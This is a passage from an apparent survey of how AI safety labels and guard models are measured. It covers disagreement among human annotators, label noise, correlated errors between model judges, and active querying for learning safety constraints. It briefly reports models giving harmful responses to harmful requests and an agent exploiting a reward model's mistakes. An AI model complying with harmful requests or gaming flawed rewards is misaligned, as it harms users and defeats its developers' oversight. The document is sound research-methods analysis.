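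When a model has tools, a low failure rate may mean only that it rarely uses them. Command R 7B had the lowest rate in the study by Gupta and colleagues, but it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were forbidden. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, Mistral 7B called the web tool for only 8% of harmful requests, but it answered most of the others from memory and gave harmful responses to 67% of the requests overall.

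## Annotation studies of disagreement about what is unacceptable

Attack success and over-refusal rates are calculated as if every request had a correct label. Nearly everyone would agree that a chatbot should not explain how to make nerve gas, but people often disagree about whether insults, political jokes and sexual images are acceptable. Most labelling projects collect only three to five opinions per item, which is too few to show how divided people are, so some researchers have asked dozens of people to rate the same items.

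### How far people disagree

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part of the collection, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations. The raters answered 16 questions on topics such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made the rating unsafe. After the researchers removed 19 unreliable raters, just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

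The ratings are sensitive to mistakes because a single "yes" marks a conversation as unsafe. Someone who answers "yes" by mistake to 2% of the questions would rate 28% of completely harmless conversations unsafe, since there are 16 questions per conversation and 1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 0.28.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, give the agreement on these conversations as 0.24 on Krippendorff's alpha. The formula is

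α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is how often two ratings of the same item differ, and D_e is how often two ratings drawn from the whole collection would differ. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Suppose a third of all ratings are "unsafe" and the rest are "safe". Two ratings drawn at random then differ 44% of the time. With an alpha of 0.24, two people who rate the same conversation still differ 34% of the time.

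Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, found the same level of agreement about images. Their DIVE dataset has 1,000 computer-generated images with the prompts that produced them. The 637 raters came from 30 groups, defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and scored harm on a five-point scale. But the researchers picked images that had divided earlier raters, so people would probably agree more about ordinary images.

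In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six ratings for each post about one of eight social groups, three from members of that group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm that members did not, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. Making all the outsiders' labels a little stricter, or all of them a little more lenient, would therefore not correct their ratings.

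| Collection | Items | Ratings per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (350-conversation part) | 350 conversations | 123 | 0.24 |
| DIVE | 1,000 images with prompts | about 32 | 0.24 |
| ModelCitizens | 6,822 posts | 6 | 0.30 to 0.47, depending on the group |

The 27.5% is hard to interpret alone, because two panels of three people from the same group would also disagree sometimes. If 30% of a population finds a post toxic, the majority verdicts of two three-person panels from that population will differ 34% of the time. Better evidence of a real difference is that members' and outsiders' ratings differed by more than chance would explain, and in opposite directions for different groups.

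Experts can also disagree with a large crowd. In DICES, a trust-and-safety expert's label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. Adding more people to the crowd would hardly change this, since the majority label from about 100 people is already fairly stable.

### Telling mistakes from differences of value

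Two people may label an item differently because one was careless, because they understood the question differently, or because they have different values. The labels look the same in all three cases, so researchers need other evidence to identify the cause.

To exclude careless raters, Aroyo and colleagues recorded how long each rating took and removed 19 of the 123 raters (15%) who were suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Xu and colleagues calculated alpha from all 123 raters, so careless rating probably explains some of the low agreement. Showing people a few items twice would also help identify careless raters, because they are likely to give different answers.

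Raters' comments can show that a question was unclear. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 comments on the DIVE images. One image came from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping". Some raters called it violent because it seemed to show a man covered in blood, while others pointed to the word "paint" in the prompt. They disagreed about whether to judge the picture alone or with its prompt, which one more sentence in the instructions could have settled. Raters also treated distorted faces and poor image quality as harmful, although the task had no category for these. The comments were optional, and a third of the raters left none.

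Missing context can also cause disagreement, but adding context does not always reduce it. When Suvarna and colleagues added an earlier comment and a reply to each post, group members and outsiders agreed more about posts concerning Asian and Black people, but less about posts concerning the other six groups.

If annotators disagree because their values differ, each person's labels should follow a consistent pattern. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that training a model on individuals' past labels made it considerably better at predicting their ratings. Random slips would not be predictable, although a consistent misreading of the instructions would be. The evidence that values differ is therefore strongest when people have clear instructions, give consistent answers and can explain them.

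### How much demographics explain

Rastogi and colleagues found small average differences between demographic groups, though they regard demographics as a crucial proxy for different viewpoints. The chance that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for Generation Z compared with Generation X. The differences by gender and ethnicity were smaller when people judged how harmful others would find the image.

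*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in labels for sexism to differences between tweets, and describes demographics as secondary. Yet in the same analysis, a Black annotator had 5.5 times the odds of a White annotator of labelling a tweet sexist. Both results can be true if most tweets are clear cases. If a White annotator has a 1% chance of labelling a tweet sexist, a Black annotator's chance is only 5%, but if the White annotator's chance is 30%, the Black annotator's is 70%, which would reverse the majority label.

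Demographics are much less useful for predicting what one person will say. *Beyond Demographics* found that training a model with each rater's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve its predictions. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) similarly found that, across eight datasets, demographics explained about 5% of the variation between raters on average, and cultural background also about 5%. Most of the variation was therefore between people with similar backgrounds.

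Small average differences can still matter for particular items. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters from one ethnic group and compared them with panels drawn from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each tended to flag 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panels passed. A company that recruited no one from these groups would probably miss such cases.

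Saakyan and colleagues looked for similar gaps between cultures. They used the World Values Survey to divide countries into four groups, by whether their values were more traditional or secular and whether they put more weight on survival or self-expression. In six of the eight datasets, cultural background improved predictions even after they accounted for demographics. It did not improve them in DIVE, where all the raters lived in the United Kingdom or the United States.

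An item counted as culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one of the four groups would probably find it unsafe. One example was an angry comment about the Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expressive group found it offensive, but all five from the traditional, self-expressive group did. About 10% of items met the definition in most of the datasets, and about 3% did under a stricter threshold.

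The 10% may include many chance results. If 30% of people in each of two cultures found an item unsafe, it would still count as culturally sensitive 17% of the time by chance with three raters from each culture, the minimum the study allowed. A threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.5 would reduce this to about 2%. Many items had more raters, so the effect of chance is probably smaller, but the 3% is a safer estimate.

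### Why small sets suffer most

If 30% of people find an item unacceptable, a single rater picked at random will mark it unacceptable 30% of the time. The majority of three raters will do so with probability

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216,

or 22% of the time. With five raters it is 16%.

This does limited damage in a large dataset, which contains many similar items whose labels mostly match the majority view. But if a small set has only one item of that kind, the learner has a 22% chance of getting only the minority view, even with three raters. If the set has ten such items on different subjects, the chance that at least one gets the minority label is 91%.

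Random mistakes also increase the number of labels needed. Write "acceptable" as +1 and "unacceptable" as −1, and suppose each label flips with probability r. An average label of m then becomes

(1 − r)m + r(−m) = (1 − 2r)m.

The signal shrinks to 1 − 2r times its original size. Random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the weaker signal takes 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many labels.

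| Labels flipped | Labels needed for each clean label |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 |

If a fifth of the pharmacist's 300 labels were flipped at random, they would be worth about 108 clean ones.

The rule assumes that every item has a correct label, that flips are independent, and that the flip rate is the same for all items and both labels. Real disagreement breaks these assumptions. Annotators disagree most on borderline cases, which are often the ones that active querying selects. Their disagreement can also run mostly in one direction, as it did between the DICES crowd and the experts, and collecting more labels from the same crowd does not remove such a difference.

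When mistakes are random and items are plentiful, labelling more items once is more efficient than labelling each item three times. Taking the majority of three labels lowers an error rate of 20% to about 10%. Matching 100 clean labels then takes 159 items and 478 labels, while single labelling takes 278 items and 278 labels. Repeated labels are more useful when suitable items are rare, or in a test set, where a wrong label can make a correct answer count as wrong.

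### Combining labels from people who disagree

A majority vote is the simplest way to resolve disagreement, and it removes isolated slips. But it records a 51-to-49 vote the same way as a 100-to-0 vote, and the result depends on who votes. In DIVE, the majority vote of raters trained in safety policy passed many images in the bias category that the more diverse raters found harmful. This probably overstates how often the policy raters miss harm, because the image selection favoured images that their majority had passed.

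Developers can instead model each group separately. Xu and colleagues built a network in which annotators' demographics determine which parts predict their ratings. It beat the other methods in every demographic group on a toxicity dataset with 107,620 items and 17,172 annotators. On the DICES conversations, where demographics had little influence, a fine-tuned Llama model did better. Modelling groups also takes many labels. Ten ratings from each of DIVE's 30 groups would mean 300 labels per image.

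Even with a model that accurately predicts every group's judgements, someone must still decide whose judgement should count. Suvarna and colleagues treat the ratings of the targeted group as the standard for toxicity. This is reasonable for insults aimed at that group, but many requests, such as one for advice on picking locks, have no obvious target. Always siding with whichever group says "unsafe" would protect more people from harm, but Saakyan and colleagues warn that it could lead to over-refusal and censorship.

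A third approach keeps the full distribution of ratings. If a dataset records that 30% of people find an item unacceptable, developers can have a children's chatbot refuse it and a tool for novelists answer it. But measuring that share takes many ratings. If three of ten raters object, the true share could be from about 11% to 60%. With 104 raters, the number left in DICES after the exclusions, the range would be about 22% to 39%.

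Language models are not yet a reliable substitute for these ratings. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict groups of people's answers to questions from 20 datasets. On a scale where 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than giving every answer equal weight, the best model scored 40.8. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where people mostly agreed but worsened them where people were divided. The models tested are now old, and the larger ones did better, so current models may be more accurate.

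### Detailed written definitions

If people disagree because a category is vague, developers can write a more detailed definition. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how Cisco does this. Each category has its own document, with required elements, decision rules, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long. When models from different companies disagree about a conversation, an AI system traces the disagreement to an unclear passage and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects.

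Berlin and Swanda gave the same documents to human annotators and to three models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1), then compared three people's labels with the models' labels on 392 conversations. For non-violent crime, the people disagreed with one another on 118 conversations (301 per 1,000) and the models on 33 (84 per 1,000). For harassment, the rates were almost equal, at 43 per 1,000 for the people and 38 for the models.

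The annotators made two common mistakes. They often filed a conversation under a related category, such as financial harm, without also marking it as non-violent crime. They also reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, instead of applying the written rules. The first mistake may be due more to the task than to people's ability to follow a long document. The models judged each category separately, and people might agree more if they did the same.

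Longer definitions also made models agree more with one another. On real chatbot conversations, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a user intended harassment in 24.1 of every 1,000 cases with a one-paragraph definition, and in 1.0 with the full document. But the longer documents exclude many cases, such as hostility towards the chatbot and fiction about invented people. Some of the improvement may come from this narrower category, since two models that flag very few conversations can't disagree often.

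With the full documents, the three models still disagreed 191 times. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these disagreements and found most of them ambiguous. Often the models cited different rules from the same document, and the right answer depended on how suspicious one should be of the user.

A detailed definition can settle what a label means, but it won't make people agree with the rule. Its writers make the choice that a majority vote would otherwise make. This may be appropriate for a company's own policy, provided the company does not present the result as everyone's view. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, combines written standards with local judgement. Three bilingual raters from the relevant place assess each answer in its legal and social context and consult the standards in borderline cases.

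### When models agree on a mistake

Agreement is good evidence of correctness only if the judges make mistakes independently, and language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using better models may not make their agreement more reliable.

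Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The standard was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes as

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, three models would be worth about 1.7.

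The nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs, but disagreed with the human majority on 29 of them. Their unanimous judgements were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same average accuracy would, when unanimous, have been right about 99.99% of the time. The models were judging language, so the exact figures may not apply to safety judgements.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models often shared a wrong answer that won the vote.

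Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness, because a model can be consistently wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed results in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and current ones would make fewer mistakes.

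Models can also agree because they all follow the same flawed written definition. Suppose the pharmacy chain's definition forbids helping "patients" get prescription drugs without a prescription and doesn't mention animals. Three models might all allow a request for a dog's medicine, and because they agreed, nobody would look for the gap. The company could find such mistakes by having a pharmacist label a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. As with tests of a model, 59 verdicts without a mistake would rule out an error rate above 5%.

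## Experiments on choosing which examples people label

Suppose a person accepts a robot moving at any speed up to some limit between 0 and 1 m/s, and objects to anything faster. To narrow the limit down to a range of 0.01 m/s, a learner first selects 0.5 m/s for the person to label. If the person accepts that speed, the limit must be higher, so the learner selects 0.75 m/s next. Each label halves the range, and seven labels bring it below 0.01 m/s.

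Random questions are much less efficient because most of them fall far from the limit. After n random labels, the range that could still contain the limit is about 2/(n + 1) wide on average, so it takes about 200 labels to bring the average width down to 0.01. Being 95% sure of a range that narrow takes about 470. A fixed list of 99 evenly spaced speeds would always be enough, so even spacing halves the 200 labels. The rest of the reduction comes from using each answer to choose the next question.

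In active querying, the learner chooses which unlabelled cases people label next. The guard-model training described earlier instead looked for difficult examples among those that already had labels.

The seven-label result assumes that only one quantity matters, that every answer is correct and that there is a single boundary. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is only a 48% chance that all seven are right, and one early mistake sends every later question to the wrong part of the scale. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises that chance to 94% if the mistakes are independent, but takes 35 labels. If the limit also depends on the robot's distance from the person, a learner that treats 100 distances separately needs 700 labels.

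A second boundary can make the method fail completely. Suppose the person objects only to speeds between 0.30 and 0.34 m/s, because the motor whines at those speeds. The learner asks about 0.5 m/s, then 0.75 m/s, then faster speeds, and the person accepts each one. The learner never asks about anything slower than 0.5 m/s and concludes that all speeds are acceptable.

### Requesting demonstrations where the constraint is uncertain

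When several quantities matter, a learner can save questions by assuming that the constraint changes gradually from one point to the next. A Gaussian process is a standard way to make this assumption precise. It estimates an unknown function and also gives the uncertainty of the estimate at every point. In a common version, one exact observation leaves an uncertainty of

1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²)

at a distance d from it, where 1 is the uncertainty before any data and ℓ sets how quickly the function can change. The uncertainty is 0.22 at half of ℓ and 0.98 at twice ℓ, where the observation is almost useless.

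Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, use a Gaussian process to decide which demonstrations to request. Their program works as follows:

1. It uses the KKT conditions to find points where the hidden constraint held the demonstrator back. These points lie on the boundary, and the equations also show which way the boundary faces there.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to these points and directions. The estimated function is zero on the boundary and positive in the forbidden region.
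3. It draws several possible constraints that are consistent with the data. On the boundary of each one, it finds the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
4. It chooses a start and a goal so that the shortest permitted path between them should press against the boundary near that point. To learn about the back of a pillar, for example, it would request a path from one side of the back to the other. It can't know whether the forbidden region bulges outwards or curves inwards there, so it prepares a start and a goal for each case.
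5. It adds the new demonstrations to the data and repeats the process.

The baseline used random sampling instead. Qiu and colleagues tested both methods on thousands of points and counted how many each one wrongly classified as safe or unsafe:

| Simulated system | Hidden constraint | Errors, random sampling | Errors, active querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | First curved shape | 2.12% | 0.04% |
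| Unicycle | Second curved shape | 0.88% | 0.00% |
| Unicycle | Third curved shape | 5.08% | 0.44% |
| Quadcopter | Hourglass | 5.77% | 0.81% |
| Point moving in a plane | Rectangle | 3.08% | 2.38% |

Active querying made fewer errors than the baseline in every case, and less than a tenth as many on the third unicycle shape. Most of the baseline's extra errors were near the boundary, where accuracy matters most for a robot. Active querying helped least on the rectangle, perhaps because a Gaussian process fits smooth shapes better than corners. Qiu and colleagues report that active querying was also more accurate for a seven-joint robot arm, both in simulation and on real hardware. They give no error rates for the arm because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample well.

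The demonstrations came from an optimisation program that obeyed the true constraint, so the experiments did not test whether people can answer such requests, or how far the learned boundary would shift if a cautious person kept extra distance from it. The method that selects the requests may also choose a forbidden start or goal, because its settings allow some points with only an estimated 55% chance of being safe, and others with 30%. A person could refuse to start there, which would be informative, but the published procedure does not use refusals.

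#### Acting under uncertainty instead of asking

A robot can also keep considering every constraint that fits the demonstrations and learn more as it works. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) presents a method that gives zero probability to constraints the demonstrations rule out and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The robot then plans a route whose chance of breaking the constraint is below a chosen level, updates the probabilities with what it senses on the way, and plans again.

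Suppose the limit in an aisle is equally likely to be anywhere between 7 m and 9 m. A robot that accepts a 10% risk can go to 7.2 m. If it gets there without a violation, the limit must be between 7.2 m and 9 m, so accepting another 10% risk lets it go to 7.38 m. No person has to label anything, but the robot may break the rule while it is learning, and it must be able to sense when it has done so. The method therefore suits a rule against lightly bumping a box better than a rule against holding a knife too close to someone's face.

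### Asking about behaviour that never happened

People can also judge behaviour that a program has only imagined, so that no real failure has to occur. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced this approach under the name ReQueST. It first trains a world model on recorded behaviour, then uses the model to create imaginary behaviour for a person to label as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and their average prediction sets the reward. ReQueST looks for four kinds of behaviour:

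| Imagined behaviour | Why a label is useful |
|---|---|
| The networks disagree about it | The answer is likely to change their predictions |
| It has a very high predicted reward | The networks may be wrong about something they consider good |
| It has a very low predicted reward | Unsafe states are otherwise rare in the training data |
| It differs from everything labelled so far | Early in training, the networks' disagreement is a poor guide to what they don't know |

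To create a question, the program looks for the behaviour τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how well τ fits the kind of behaviour wanted, p is its probability according to the world model, and λ sets the weight of realism. If λ is zero, the program may produce images that a person can't make sense of. If λ is very large, it produces only ordinary behaviour, which teaches the learner little.

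In a simple navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. The comparison methods learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. However, in these tests a program supplied the labels in place of a person, and the world model learned from random movements, which could be unsafe in a real environment.

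In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea with people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena, and in one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring while trying to stay safe, and produced about 15,000 recordings for the world model. A contractor then watched short clips generated by the model and drew a curve for each, showing how good or bad every moment was. Of the 700 curves, 500 were for random behaviour and 200 for behaviour with a very high or very low predicted reward.

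The trained agent collected two of the three apples on average. In the version with the edge, the whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of the remaining falls were contractors' mistakes while exploring. Removing the recordings with these mistakes and then collecting new feedback made no significant difference to the agent's safety.

The last result is surprising because world models can be badly wrong about failures missing from their training data, as in the earlier example of the car that seemed to jump to safety. The explanation may be that the contractor marked moments near the edge as bad, so the world model only had to show the edge, not a fall. That would not work for a failure with no visible warning.

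Choosing better questions might also have saved little human time in the human study. Drawing the 700 curves took ten hours, or 6% of the human time, and exploration took the rest. Even if better questions had halved the time spent on feedback, the total would have fallen by only 3%. The label count could be given as 700 curves or as the roughly 25,000 reward values they supplied. None of the four comparison agents received the same feedback on randomly chosen clips, so the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't measure the benefit of active querying.

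The later filter for spilled sweets also searches a world model's predictions for danger, but its labels came from real recordings. Labelling imagined behaviour could reduce the need to spill sweets on purpose, if the world model showed spills realistically enough for people to judge.

### Expert labels for confusing advertisements

Google has reported a much larger reduction in labelled examples from active querying. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how the company chooses examples for training models to detect advertisements that break its policies, such as clickbait. A language model first labels a large collection of advertisements using a written description of the policy. A program then groups the advertisements labelled as clickbait and, separately, those labelled as harmless. Where groups of the two kinds overlap,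 the program finds pairs of similar advertisements with different labels and sends them to experts.

Such a pair helps teach the model where the boundary between two labels lies. Suppose the model labels "This trick will change your life" as clickbait and "This app will change your mornings" as harmless. The expert's own labels for the two show whether the boundary really lies between them. The researchers fine-tuned the model on some of the experts' labels and tested it on the others, then repeated the process with the improved model.

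They tried this with two sizes of Gemini Nano on an easier and a harder task. The scores are Cohen's kappa between the model and the experts, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce:

| Model | Task | About 100,000 crowd labels | Selected examples with expert labels | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-1, 1.8 billion parameters | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
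| Nano-1, 1.8 billion parameters | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Nano-2, 3.25 billion parameters | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Nano-2, 3.25 billion parameters | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The smaller model did about as well with a few hundred selected examples as with the crowd's 100,000 labels. The larger model did considerably better with the selected examples, but its agreement with the experts levelled off well below the experts' agreement with one another.

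The 10,000-fold reduction in the post's title refers to larger models that Google uses in its products, and the post gives no detailed results for them. In the published experiments, the training sets had 250 to 450 examples, which is 220 to 400 times fewer than the crowd's 100,000. The experts also labelled 150 to 250 examples for testing. If two experts judged every example, they produced about 800 labels for the harder task and 1,300 for the easier one, or 125 and 77 times fewer than the crowd. That is still a large reduction, but an expert's label presumably costs more than a crowd worker's.

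Selection can't account for the whole improvement, because the labels also came from different people. On the selected examples, the crowd's agreement with the experts was only 0.59 for the easier task and 0.41 for the harder one. A model trained on the crowd's labels therefore learned a somewhat different rule from the one used to test it. The crowd probably agreed with the experts more on ordinary advertisements, because the selected examples were confusing.

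The share of training examples that broke the policy also changed, from about 5% of the crowd's examples to about 40% of the experts'. To separate these effects, Google would need to train one model on crowd labels for the selected advertisements and another on expert labels for random ones. If fewer than 1% of advertisements break the policy, as with clickbait, 450 random ones would include fewer than five violations, putting the second model at a severe disadvantage. The comparison would be fairer if the second model's examples were selected to include a similar share of violations, without favouring confusing ones.

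Krause and Chang say that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' agreement is above 0.8. On the harder task, agreement was 0.78 and the larger model still improved, so the threshold is probably only a rough guide.

### Letting a model label the easy cases

Developers can train the model on its own labels for the other cases instead of leaving them out. Ng, Lim and colleagues tested this in *General Hazard Detection* (2026) with photographs of traffic, construction sites and warehouses. The model had to decide whether each picture complied with a written safety rule, broke it or had nothing to do with it. One rule covered the use of ladders and another the lifting of heavy objects.

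The model answered each question twice, with a different prompt each time. If the answers differed or the model had low confidence, a person supplied the label. Otherwise, the model's answer became the label. After each round of training, the researchers added more pictures and repeated the process.

| Setting | Human labels, all cases | Human labels, selected cases | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, selected cases |
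|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4,035 | 1,054 | 89.6% | 89.2% |
| Construction | 3,995 | 1,362 | 90.6% | 89.8% |
| Warehouse | 4,000 | 1,246 | 83.2% | 89.6% |

Accuracy fell little or not at all when people labelled only 26% to 34% of the training cases. In warehouses it was higher than with the full set of human labels, which is odd because the selected labels were a subset of that set. Retraining over several rounds may have helped, or the single run with all the labels may have gone badly.

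Each setting also had 500 labelled cases for deciding when to stop training and 500 for the final test. If these are included, the traffic model needed 2,054 human labels instead of 5,035, and the reduction is 59% rather than 74%.

Most of the human labels came from the first round, which was not very selective. In the traffic setting, people labelled 863 of the first 1,500 cases but only 191 of the next 2,500. Accuracy was already 85.6% after the first round. When annotators also explained their judgements in that round, accuracy was 90.4%, slightly above the result of the full procedure. The explanations reduced the number of labels needed, but writing one takes longer than choosing between three options.

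Ng and colleagues compared their method only with labelling everything. A model trained on 1,054 randomly chosen human labels might have done nearly as well, especially if it had also labelled the remaining cases itself.

### When people are still deciding what they mean

The speed example assumes that the person has a fixed limit in mind before the first question. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) studies people who start with a vague idea and work out what they mean as they look at examples. For instance, someone may be sure that salad is healthy until they see one covered in creamy dressing.

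Their system first suggests types of image that might belong to the category, and the person accepts or rejects each type. A language model then describes borderline cases, and a search engine finds images that match. The system groups these images so that each batch concerns a single question, such as how much dressing is too much. The person labels the batch and can explain the labels. A language model then proposes several new definitions, and the system keeps the one that best fits all the labels so far. A vision-language model uses this definition as its instructions, so no model needs retraining.

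Nine people without professional moderation experience took part in 18 sessions of about 90 minutes. Each used the new system for one category and searched for borderline images by hand for the other. One category was healthy food and the other was "paid to play", meaning images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Afterwards, each person labelled 200 test images according to their own definition. These are the average F1 scores:

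| Category | Method | Short description only | After the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play | Manual search | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food | Manual search | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The improvement was larger with Agile Deliberation in both categories, but only four or five people used each method for each category. The two healthy-food groups also had very different ideas of the category. Before the session, the model's judgements already matched the manual group's well (0.82), which left much less room for improvement. All nine participants preferred Agile Deliberation and reported less effort with it.

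The higher scores came from fewer false alarms, but the classifier caught 63% of "paid to play" images, down from 80%, so it missed nearly twice as many as before. That trade-off may be acceptable for misleading advertisements, but it would be a bad one for a filter meant to catch dangerous material. A safety version could choose definitions by a score that penalises misses more heavily than false alarms.

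### Confident mistakes

A common form of active querying has people label the cases that the model rates as close to 50% likely to be unacceptable. It can't correct mistakes the model makes with confidence. Suppose the pharmacy chain's guard model gives a request for a dog's prescription medicine only a 2% chance of being unacceptable. If the request is unacceptable, its label would be useful for training, but thousands of other messages will come first in the queue.

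Wang and colleagues avoided using the model's confidence for this reason. They note that vision-language models can be confident about images people find ambiguous and unsure about images people find clear. They instead had a language model look for borderline cases by reasoning about the definition. They did not compare this with a confidence-based version, so the study doesn't show how many more mistakes it finds. A language model could also fail to suggest the dog's medicine if it takes "patients" to mean only people.

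ReQueST's more direct remedy is to ask a person about the behaviour that the model rates most highly. If the model wrongly gives driving across the grass a high rating, ReQueST will generate a hypothetical example of a car doing so, and the person can correct the rating. This works well for mistakes that an agent would exploit, as the Road Runner program exploited the Blocker's mistakes. A chatbot's guard model has no equivalent reward to maximise, although developers could have another model search for harmful requests that the guard confidently allows.

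In the hazard study, the program compared each of the model's confident answers with the nearest group of cases that people had labelled. If the model classified a worker on a ladder as obeying the rules but the nearest group consisted of violations, the answer counted for less in training. The program did not send such cases to a person, so a wrong label could remain in the data with a lower weight. The published comparisons do not include a run without this check, so its benefit is hard to judge.

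Google's method can also miss confident mistakes. It selects similar advertisements with different labels, so if the first model labels every advertisement of some kind harmless, there may be no such pair to send to the experts.

Another option is to reserve some labels for a random sample of the cases the model is confident about. Suppose a guard model is confident about 9,000 of 10,000 messages and wrong about 90 of them. Labelling all 1,000 uncertain messages would reveal none of those 90 mistakes. Labelling 100 random confident ones would have a 63% chance of revealing at least one. But if only nine of the mistakes concern animals, the chance of finding at least one of those is less than 10%. A random sample is a good way to estimate how common confident mistakes are, but it is likely to miss rare kinds.

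### Rare categories

Halving a range requires at least one case on each side of the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. If 1% of messages are unacceptable, a person has to label 100 random messages on average to find the first. Until the learner has an unacceptable example, its uncertainty is little help in finding one.

The studies deal with this by using a model that already has some information about the category. Google starts with a language model given a description of the policy, *Agile Deliberation* uses one to write search queries, and ReQueST generates hypothetical states with a low predicted reward. Google's experts therefore saw a much higher share of violations than the crowd did, and spent much less time on obviously harmless advertisements.

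However, the first model also determines which violations people see. Suppose 0.5% of advertisements are clickbait, and the model flags 1% of all advertisements, a fifth of them correctly. People labelling the flagged advertisements will then find clickbait in one of every five, instead of one in 200 if they chose advertisements at random. But the flagged set contains only 40% of all clickbait, and further rounds will find the rest only if it resembles the cases already found. Krause and Chang acknowledge that the first model catches a low share of violations.

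The hazard study does not test this problem, because the researchers searched for pictures of each hazard by keyword and collected roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones. On a real building site, nearly every picture might show people following the rules.

A set with many violations also misleads developers about how a filter will perform in use. If a filter catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases, 86% of its flags are correct when 40% of the test cases are violations, but only 8% are correct when 1% of real cases are violations. Developers therefore need a separate random sample to estimate over-refusal.

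### Questions on which people disagree

Active querying often selects borderline cases, on which annotators disagree and even one person may be inconsistent. Suppose the person in the speed example answers inconsistently within 0.05 m/s of the limit. After four correct answers, the remaining range is about 0.06 m/s wide, so the last three questions all fall where the answers are unreliable. Those three labels make the estimate look more precise but not much more accurate.

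A label does not show what the person was unsure about. *Agile Deliberation* groups images around one question and asks for a reason when the person and the model disagree, which helps the person decide on a general rule. People can still change their minds later in the session, but the system checks each new definition against all the earlier labels, including any they would now give differently. It works with one person at a time, so it can clarify that person's definition but can't settle a disagreement between two people.

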